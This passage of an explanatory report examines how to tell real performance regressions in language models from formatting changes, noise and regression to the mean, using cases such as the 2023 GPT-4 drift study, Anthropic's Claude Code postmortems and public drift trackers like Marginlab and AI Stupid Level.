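| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering questions with a Wikipedia search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The critics were right that formatting caused the whole fall in the code score. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version solved 26. The code itself may have improved, though with only 50 problems the rise is not quite significant in an unpaired comparison (1.9 standard errors).

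The prime-number result is less clear-cut. If half the numbers in the mixed test were composite, always answering "prime" would score 50%, so the March version must have done more than that to reach 84%. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, so that the models could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 pass that filter, so their finding that the two versions were equally bad holds for unusually hard composites. The March version could often identify ordinary composites correctly, while the June version answered "composite" to nearly everything.

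Performance did fall for anyone who used that prompt. The results on happy numbers suggest why. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) The June version did slightly better than the March one when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, but 48 points worse when it did. It had largely stopped following that request: its answers on the primes averaged 4 characters, compared with 821 in March. This looks like a change in behaviour, but proving that the ability survived would have required a prompt that brought the June version back to about 84%. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability, but their published test had changed the numbers, not the prompt.

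Formatting can also create false gains. The search agent's question-answering score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% largely because the March version often wrote its answers in a form that the surrounding software could not read. In one case, the March version found the right answer, but the software returned an error message.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change of behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, since a program that relies on one answer format may break. The difference affects what we can infer about AI progress from a lower score, and whether a new prompt can fix the problem.

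### Comparing two versions on the same items

Most score drops between versions are far smaller than these, so the tester first has to rule out chance. Suppose an old and a new version each answer the same 500 items once.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 380 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 55 |

The old version scores 420 out of 500, or 84%, and the new one 405, or 81%. Someone who has only these two scores must treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

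$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{500}+\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{500}} = 0.0240$$

The 3-point fall is 1.25 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

A paired comparison looks at the change on each item. The 435 items on which the versions agree count as zero, the 40 losses as −1 and the 25 gains as +1. With *b* losses and *c* gains among *n* items, the standard error is

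$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.13-0.0009}{500}} = 0.0161$$

Now *z* is 1.87, which is much stronger evidence from the same answers but still just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.1, so the tester should neither announce a regression nor rule one out.

The two totals do not determine the paired result. If the new version had lost only 20 items and gained 5, the scores would still be 84% and 81%, but *z* would be 3.0 and the regression would be clear. Miller gives a general version of the calculation, which also works for partial credit:

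$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' scores across items, 0.55 in the example. He recommends that developers publish *ρ* along with the difference and its standard error. Readers could then check a claimed gain or fall without seeing the individual answers.

Some of the 65 changed items would probably have changed even without an update. Chen and colleagues tested this by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while answers from the two versions differed on 27%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that neither this study nor several later ones state the smallest change they could detect. If 7% of 500 items switched between right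 and wrong at random, the score would typically move by about 1.2 points with no change in the model.

### Losses under a rising average

The average score doesn't show that the new version in the example also fails 40 items that the old one solved, or 8% of the test. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these failures negative flips, and their share of all items the negative flip rate. The new score equals the old score minus the negative flip rate plus the rate of flips in the other direction. A model could therefore gain 2 points by fixing 10% of the items and breaking 8%, which would leave users worse off if their work resembles the broken items.

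*MUSCLE* (2024) found such flips in a range of language-model updates, and found more of them when the overall gain was small. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because for a fixed number of changed items, a smaller net gain means more losses.

Counting flips from single runs is unreliable, however, because an item that a model solves half the time will often flip by luck. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a change on an item as reliable if the chance of a right answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for testing many items. When they shuffled the version labels at random, almost no changes met this rule.

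| Update | Test | Change in average | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
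| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update lowered scores on some items, even in the four cases where the average rose. The shares of items with lower scores are probably larger than on a typical benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that the models solved only some of the time. They left out GPQA Diamond because it had too few such items.

They also picked one run per model at random to see what an ordinary test would have shown. In these single runs, 175 items went from right to wrong across all their comparisons, including a direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Only 87 of these were reliable losses, and another 115 reliable losses did not show up in the single runs. Comparing one run of each model is therefore a poor way to identify which items an update broke, even when the average is fairly accurate.

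Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can make a new version appear to have forgotten answers. If both versions guess at random on a question with four options, the old version will be right and the new one wrong about 19% of the time. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) subtracts the expected effect of guessing before it counts an item as forgotten.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the old model's low confidence does not fully explain the losses, and that the best predictor depends on the kind of task. A tester who rechecks only the items that the old version barely got right may therefore miss some of the losses.

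### Why later models scored lower

GPT-5.6 Sol's two falls have different causes. On IFBench, Sol gave 4,534 wrong answers out of 15,000 and GPT-5.5 gave 4,528, but formatting failures rose from 771 for GPT-5.5 to 1,352 for Sol. Under a looser scoring rule that tolerates small differences in format, the fall shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04. The 2023 code result showed the same pattern on a larger scale. This change in behaviour still matters to anyone whose software needs the exact format.

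The fall on Omni-MATH looks more like a real loss. Sol had no formatting failures there, and it used about as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.5, so shorter output does not explain the fall. With 50 attempts at each problem, chance variation in the answers is also unlikely to explain it. But the test had only 100 problems. If scores on the problems that reliably changed moved by 50 points on average, the standard error for olympiad problems in general is about 2.4 points. The 4.1-point fall is therefore good evidence that Sol does worse on these problems, but weak evidence that it is worse at hard mathematics as a whole. Xu and Wu also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so Sol might recover the loss at a higher setting.

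A trade-off explains much of an earlier fall in scores among OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares o3 with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The newer model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1, but it also hallucinated (made up facts) on 33%, compared with 16%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong.

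If the remaining questions are ones that the models declined to answer, o1 declined 37% and o3 only 8%. Compared with o1, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions, which raised the share of correct answers by 12 points and the share of wrong answers by 17. o1 is therefore the better model if a wrong answer does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. o3 had not lost knowledge, but it was worse at declining questions it could not answer correctly.

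A newer model can hallucinate less without being less accurate. On a different test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol and had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a much larger fall on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find particular passages among many similar ones in a long text. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, cites a score of 59.2% with about 256,000 tokens of text, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. With a million tokens, the score fell from 78.3% to 32.2%, according to the technology site allthings.how. The site also reports that Anthropic is phasing out the test because the company says its stacked distractors do not resemble real use. Anthropic prefers GraphWalks, in which a model follows links through a long text. On that test, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 at tracing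 several links in a row.

Anthropic may be right that the skill matters little, but that does not explain why the score fell. Drops of 33 and 46 points are too large to be noise, and the score fell at both lengths. Opus 4.7 seems to have become worse at this kind of retrieval while improving at other work with long texts. This looks like a trade-off, though the scores do not show whether the training that produced the gains also caused the loss.

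Sometimes only the test or the scoring has changed. Anthropic notes on its launch page for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model's AutomationBench score is lower than it would be in practice, because the tester ran it without fallback models and counted every safeguard intervention as a failure. Published figures can also change after a launch. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours of announcing the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. An analyst who compared Astra's original figure with a later model's corrected figure could easily have misjudged the size of the change.

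### Retesting a record holder

A new version can also score lower because its predecessor was lucky. A record score often includes some luck that will not repeat, so a record holder tends to score lower when someone tests it again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If true scores and noise are both roughly normally distributed, the expected score on a retest is

$$\mu + r(s-\mu), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

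where *s* is the first score, *μ* is the average of comparable models, and *r* is the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences.

Suppose comparable models average 80%, their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then *r* is 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64. A model that sets a record with 85% should score 83.2% on a retest, 1.8 points lower, even though the model has not changed. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one would score below the record about 83% of the time, and a careless reader would mistake the lower score for a regression.

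The remedy is to rerun the old version alongside the new one and compare only the fresh scores. Anthropic did something like this for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The model scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard and 29.0% in Anthropic's own setup, a difference well within the standard error of 3.5 to 5 points. A retest on the same questions removes only prediction noise, so testers need new questions to find out whether the original ones happened to suit a model.

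The same effect distorts claims about which items got worse. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, asking each model 2,000 questions ten times. Among the 187 analyzed items that Llama 3 had got right at least 80% of the time, 105 became reliably worse and none became reliably better. But items with near-perfect scores have little room to rise, and some had reached those scores by luck. Cacioli also dropped items that both models always got right, so an item with a perfect old score was kept only if the new model sometimes failed it. The counts therefore do not show that the update mainly damaged what the old model did well. Cacioli acknowledges regression to the mean, but argues that it cannot explain why Llama declined in physics while a similar pair of Qwen models declined in law.

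Small groups of questions produce the most extreme changes, which then often reverse. In Xu and Wu's SuperGPQA results, military science, with four questions, had the largest fall of any subject from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (27.5 points), and law, with six questions, had the largest rise (24.0 points). With the next update, military science regained 16.0 points and law lost 6.0.

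## Claude Code: real regressions that evaluations missed

A served model can get worse while its name stays the same. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have often suspected this, and Anthropic has confirmed two such episodes, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Both times, users complained before the company's own evaluations showed a problem.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and offers them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a bug may affect only some requests.

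| Bug | Began | Fix | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | By 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

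The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

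The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug caused a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens to sometimes leave out the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

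Users began reporting worse answers in early August. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only when they persisted into late August. Willison (2025) quotes an early public notice that mentions a 56.5-hour degradation of Opus 4.1, but the full episode lasted about a month.

Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems, where routing errors occur.

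### How a large fall becomes a small one

A fault that affects only some requests has a smaller effect on the average over all requests. If it affects a share *f* of requests and lowers their success rate by *d* points, the average falls by *f* × *d* points. Anthropic did not publish *d* for the misrouted requests. If it was 10 points, the average would have fallen by 1.6 points in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, and by 0.08 points in early August, when 0.8% were.

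Dilution makes a fault much harder to detect than these figures suggest, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of 1/*f*. At a success rate of around 60%, an unpaired comparison needs about 380 runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall. It needs about 15,000 for a 1.6-point fall and nearly six million for a 0.08-point fall. A company that could separate the misrouted requests from the rest would need only about 380 runs on each side.

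This calculation treats each request as a separate task, but a coding agent may send dozens of requests to complete one task. If routing were random for each request and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a task with 50 requests would have a 33% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The true share of tasks with a misrouted request was probably much lower, because follow-up messages tended to stay on one server. One bad response also does not necessarily make the whole task fail.

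Several faults with different dates are even harder to recognise. Suppose one fault affects 1% of requests for two weeks and 16% for the next two. A second affects 10% in the third week only, and a third affects 5% in the fourth and fifth weeks. If the faults affect different requests and each lowers the success rate on those requests by 10 points, the overall average falls below normal by 0.1, 0.1, 2.6, 2.1 and 0.5 points in weeks one to five. A weekly test with 350 runs has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so even the third week's drop would look like ordinary noise.

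### Three product changes in 2026

The next episode involved Claude Code's own software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes, which also affected two related products. None of the changes affected the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model.

| Change | In force | Who was exposed | How Anthropic identified it |
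|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default, as most did | User complaints |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | More than a week of investigation after user reports |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Broader evaluations during the investigation |

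Anthropic doesn't say what share of traffic each of the three changes affected. It says that together they looked like broad but inconsistent degradation, because each one reached different users on a different schedule. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, the first of the three causes of the Claude Code complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) is therefore not quite right in reporting that the company's tests caught none of them. Anthropic accepted the lower intelligence in return for much shorter delays, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and the company reversed it.

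Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money at their expense. The company told Fortune (2026) that the whole industry is short of computing power, but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. It also says it never intentionally degrades its models. But Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, which made answers somewhat worse and used fewer tokens, so the suspicion had some basis.

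The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an idle session. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. The model kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Running an ordinary benchmark more often would not have caught it, because benchmarks do not normally leave an agent idle for an hour mid-task.

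The third change was one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

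The evidence for that 3% drop is limited. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give an error bar, and a search across many prompt lines and many evaluations will turn up some drops by chance. The drop is more credible because it appeared for both models. Removing one line also had little downside, so it made sense to act without stronger evidence.

According to InfoQ, Claude Code user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model more often edited code straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that it reasoned less deeply. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one change had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen but had not reduced it. The causes Anthropic later published fit the symptoms Laurenzo described well.

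Her approach has an advantage over pass rates, because each session contains many actions to count and a change in behavior can appear before tasks start to fail. But the sessions came from actual use rather than a fixed set of tasks, so some of the shift could reflect changes in the tasks.

### An outside tracker and its thresholds

Marginlab, a company that says it has no ties to model developers, built a public tracker in response to the September 2025 report. Every day it runs Claude Code on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tracker compares the pass rate over a day, a week and about a month with a baseline, and raises an alarm when the difference is significant at the 5% level. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the thresholds as of spring 2026. The last two columns of the table give the thresholds that the simple standard-error formula produces for a pass rate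 of 55%.

| Window | Runs | Marginlab's threshold | Formula, exact baseline | Formula, baseline from as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 13.8 points | 19.5 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

The daily threshold matches a calculation that treats the baseline as exactly known, and the thresholds for longer windows are slightly lower than that calculation would give. But the baseline is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. If the baseline and the window compared with it have the same number of runs, the threshold should be about 1.4 times as high.

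A fall exactly as large as the threshold raises an alarm only about half the time. The tracker would therefore have been unlikely to detect the 2025 routing bug from the average score, even if the bug's worst hour had lasted four weeks and lowered the average by 1.6 points. If nothing changed, a year of daily tests at the 5% level would still produce about 18 false alarms, half of them for apparent falls.

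### The January alarm

In late January 2026 the tracker reported a statistically significant fall for Claude Code with Opus 4.5. The pass rate was 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. With an exact baseline, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{655}} = 0.0195$$

The 4-point fall is then about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to count as significant. The result is less convincing if the baseline was calculated from only a few runs.

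| Runs behind the baseline | Standard error of the difference | *z* | Chance of a difference this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | 1.9 points | 2.1 | 4% |
| 1,400 | 2.4 points | 1.7 | 9% |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 1.5 | 14% |
| 350 | 3.3 points | 1.2 | 22% |

The tracker seems unlikely to have had a large baseline. A commenter in a discussion on the news site frontpage noticed that its graph began only on 8 January. At 50 runs a day, that allows at most 1,200 runs by the end of the month, too few for two separate groups of 655. The commenter also wondered whether the graph began at an unusually high point. If the first scores were high by chance, later scores would fall even if the service hadn't changed.

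These calculations treat the 655 runs as if each used a new task, but the tracker had repeated the same 50 tasks about 13 times each. Repeating tasks can make the evidence stronger. Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 12, and solves the other 18 half the time, for an average of 58%. Only those 18 tasks then add noise, and the standard error for 655 runs shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.2. Even if the baseline also came from 655 runs, a 4-point fall would have a *z* of about 2.4.

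But runs on the same day also share a Claude Code release and similar conditions on Anthropic's servers, so their scores may rise and fall together. If this shared daily variation had a standard deviation of 3 points, *z* would drop back to just under 2.0. A tester looking for a lasting change should count this variation as noise, but a tester who suspects that the model gets worse on busy days is trying to detect it.

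Repeating the same 50 tasks also limits how far the alarm generalizes to other work. Two tasks that went from always solved to never solved would produce the whole 4-point fall. A paired comparison of the tasks would reveal this. *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends a one-sided paired test, which checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

A co-author of SWE-bench suggested in the same discussion that the tracker use 300 tasks and run each one five or ten times a day. Five runs of each task would lower the daily threshold to about 2.5 points if the baseline were exact, but cost is the obstacle. Marginlab's makers say the current 50 daily runs cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so 1,500 runs would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

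A member of the Claude Code team replied publicly that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The reply confirmed the fault, but not that the tracker had detected it. Those three days contributed only 150 of the 655 runs, so the fault would have needed to cut their pass rate by about 17 points to lower the average by 4. That is possible, but chance or an earlier problem could equally have contributed much of the fall.

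### What the tracker showed in spring

The tracker did not raise an alarm as complaints mounted a few months later. On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". By then, the lower default effort had been in place for over a month, and the bug that deleted reasoning had been active for eleven days.

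The tracker could easily have missed both regressions. Its tasks probably never sat idle for an hour, so the bug would not have affected them. Lower effort may have had only a small effect on these tasks. A lasting 3-point fall would raise an alarm in a four-week window about 62% of the time if the baseline were known exactly, but only 36% of the time if it were estimated from another 1,400 runs. If Marginlab had calculated its baseline after 4 March, the baseline would already have included the lower effort, so no fall would have shown up.

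The prompt line would have been even harder to detect. It was in force for four days, or about 200 runs, and a 3-point fall over that many runs would raise an alarm roughly one time in seven. It also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* gives a baseline of about 54% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and about 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, so his figures deserve some caution, but with a rise of that size, a chart would show a clear improvement despite a 3-point loss from the new line.

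### Model, harness or serving?

Even if we were certain that scores in this series had fallen, we would not know what had changed. Marginlab always tests the latest release of Claude Code with Anthropic's best available model, according to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This is a sensible way to measure what customers get, but the harness, the model and the servers can all change from one day to the next. The 2025 bugs were in serving, while Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the spring problems to the harness, not the models, and either kind of fault would lower the scores.

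Brown reports a later fall from 65% to about 52% and lists a compressed version of the model, a routing change and heavy load as possible causes. We can't distinguish between them from his series. He also doesn't say how many runs the 52% is based on, so we can't easily judge how much of the fall was due to chance.

A tester could narrow down the cause by running more than one series of tests. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug and the prompt line in new releases of Claude Code, so a release older than both problems should have kept its score while the latest release's score fell. If both scores fell, that would point to the model or the servers. Running the same model through another cloud service could help separate those two causes. In 2025, misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but it never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service or reached 0.0004% on Google's. Each additional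 series needs at least as many runs as the first.

Testers can also examine the model's outputs instead of waiting for tasks to fail. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes two statistical measures for hosted models. One measures differences between output distributions within a testing period, and the other measures drift between runs. The two can rank the same services differently, so testers have to decide which kind of change matters. These measures may reveal a serving problem too small to affect a pass rate, but a shift in outputs alone cannot show whether the provider replaced the model or introduced a bug.

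## AI Stupid Level: many detectors on one board

Marginlab's tracker follows a single product. AI Stupid Level, a public website that began testing in August 2025, similarly monitors about 25 models from six developers, with separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. With that many detectors, some will raise alarms by chance. In September 2026 the site audited its past alarms and withdrew 492 of them.

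AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes four series of tests.

| Series | Schedule | What each model does |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Every four hours | Seven programming tasks, seven attempts at each |
| Reasoning | Daily | Four working sessions of five or six turns |
| Tool use | Daily | Nine tasks on an isolated machine |
| Canary | Hourly | Two short probes, two attempts at each |

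AI Stupid Level is a small company that gets its money from subscriptions, data licences and investment, and says that no model developer funds it. It designs, simulates and assesses its own detectors, so nearly all the figures about them come from the company itself. It keeps its tasks secret because developers optimised against them when they were public. The audit is easier to believe than the company's other statements, because a company that sells warnings about models getting worse has little reason to exaggerate its own false alarms.

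### The 492 withdrawn incidents

The hourly canary had produced 446 of the incidents. Its old rule raised an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without testing whether the fall was larger than noise. The canary also cut answers off at 500 tokens, so a model could fail a probe just by writing a longer answer.

*Measuring change. Informing decisions* (2026), an earlier description of AI Stupid Level's method, reports a standard deviation of 2.8 points within a day and 8.4 points between daily medians, across 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models. For a model that averages 80, a 10% fall is 8 points, slightly less than one standard deviation between days. If daily scores were normally distributed, about one day in six would be that low with no lasting change in the model. The true share was probably smaller, because the site found that most days stayed within a narrow band,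 with occasional short dips. More tests per day would not have reduced the variation between days much, since all the scores on a bad day are low.

The other 46 incidents were provider-wide alarms from a series that mixed the three suites, even though their scores are on different scales. Suppose a model normally scores 90 in coding and 60 in reasoning, and the series averages whatever results came in that day. Six coding runs and one reasoning run average 85.7. If the coding runs fail to start, the average is 60, and a detector registers a fall of 26 points although the model has not changed. A scheduling fault like this could affect all of one provider's models at once.

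The mixed series also produced 1,145 "change points", or apparent steps in a model's scores. The company has kept these in its records, where they make up 70% of the 1,635 change points and incidents it counts, though anyone can identify them by date. It also stopped applying a curve to the scores after two identical rounds of tests showed that the curve was causing large swings.

### Adding up small falls

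The site's present rule for lasting declines is the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up small falls over many days instead of judging each day alone. It belongs to a family of cumulative-sum methods for detecting a change in a series as it arrives. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Page's work in 1954 and describes its central trade-off, between false alarms and delay. The test keeps a running total *m*:

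$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (\bar{x}_t - x_t - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t - \min_{s \le t} m_s > \lambda$$

Here *x*ₜ is the day's score and *x̄*ₜ is the average of all scores since the detector last restarted. The tolerance *δ* is 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. The threshold *λ* is 30 points for coding and reasoning and 50 for tool use. For tool use, the total must also stay above the threshold for three daily runs. A detector needs ten daily results before it can raise an alarm, and it restarts after every alarm and every change to the tests.

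In the following example, a model scores 80 for ten days and then 72.

| Day | Score | Average so far | Added to *m* | Distance of *m* above its lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 11 | 72 | 79.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 12 | 72 | 78.7 | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| 13 | 72 | 78.2 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| 14 | 72 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 72 | 77.3 | 4.3 | 26.1 |
| 16 | 72 | 77.0 | 4.0 | 30.1 |

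On each normal day the total falls by 1 point to a new low, so the last column stays at zero. After the scores drop, that column climbs every day, and the alarm goes off on the sixth day of low scores. In a real series, ordinary highs and lows mostly cancel out, while a lasting fall in scores keeps raising the total.

The fourth column also shrinks as the fall continues, because the low scores pull down the average the detector compares them with. This can make the detector miss a small fall. If the model had dropped by only 3 points on day 11 and the scores had no noise, the last column would peak at 12 and then decline, without ever triggering the alarm. With 30 days of history before the drop, the alarm would take 27 days, and with 60 days of history, 19. Each change to the tests therefore leaves the detector unable to detect a fall for ten days and less sensitive for several weeks after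 that.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The company tested the rule by adding falls of known size to simulated series, repeating each combination of noise and fall 400 times. The table shows the share of falls detected within 30 days and the median number of days to the first alarm.

| Day-to-day noise (standard deviation) | 3-point fall | 5 points | 8 points | 10 points | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
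| 1.5 points | 91% (18 days) | 100% (8) | 100% (4) | 100% (3) | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% (15 days) | 100% (7) | 100% (4) | 100% (3) | One per 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% (11 days) | 98% (5) | 99% (3) | 99% (2) | One per 180 days |

Detection is faster when there is more noise, because the noise often lifts the total part of the way to the threshold before any fall begins. This also makes false alarms much more common.

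In September the median model's scores varied by 2.0 points from day to day in reasoning and 3.9 in tool use. The noisiest model's tool-use scores varied by 7.2 points, which is beyond the range of the table. The ordinary threshold would have produced about two false alarms a month in tool use across the whole board. The stricter rule reduces this to one every three to four months, but it catches a lasting 3-point fall within 30 days less than half the time. It still catches a 5-point fall 96% of the time, after a median of 15 days.

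AI Stupid Level acknowledges that the detector will miss lasting falls of about 2 points or less. It also says that the detector ignores a one-day dip of any size, but under the published formula a large enough dip could trigger it. For coding and reasoning, a drop of 35 points on the eleventh day would immediately take the total past 30. The coding detector uses the median of the day's runs, so the dip would have to last most of the day to affect it. Reasoning has only one run a day, so a single bad run would be enough.

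The simulated rates also hold only if the simulated noise resembles real noise. If a model's bad days come in clusters, a few in a row look like the start of a lasting fall. In 1,332 model-days, an earlier version of the detector raised seven alarms that the company could not link to any known change, or about one per 190 model-days. With so few alarms, the 95% interval is wide, from one per 90 model-days to one per 470. The company rightly declines to call this a false-alarm rate, since some of the seven may have been real changes that nobody announced.

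According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, all 75 detectors (25 models times three suites) were running on 8 November 2026 and none had fired, though they had only been able to fire since early October. This is fairly good evidence that no model had a large, lasting drop on these tasks in that month. It is only weak evidence against drops of 2 or 3 points, and it can't show whether a model got worse before its detector began to collect scores.

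### A faster test for sudden falls

Because the Page–Hinkley test takes days, the hourly canary now checks for sudden collapses. It compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the previous seven days, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of scores vary equally. It raises an incident only if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The incident stays open until the gap closes.

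In a replay of past data, the canary detected all 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, with a median delay of four hours. That puts the true detection rate for such falls above about 85%. But a rule with a 12-point minimum should easily detect a 50-point fall, and the replay does not show how well the canary detects a fall of 15 points.

The canary makes 1,200 comparisons a day (25 models, two windows and 24 checks), so about 12 would pass at the 1% level by chance even if nothing had changed. Welch's test also assumes that the hourly scores are independent, which they are not if a whole day's scores tend to be low together. Most of the protection against false alarms must therefore come from the 12-point minimum.

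### Correcting for many tests

False alarms add up across the detectors on a board as they do over weekly checks of one model. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If each detector gives one false alarm every 180 days, 25 of them produce about four a month, so a single alarm on that board means very little. At one false alarm per 4,400 days, even 75 detectors would produce only one every two months.

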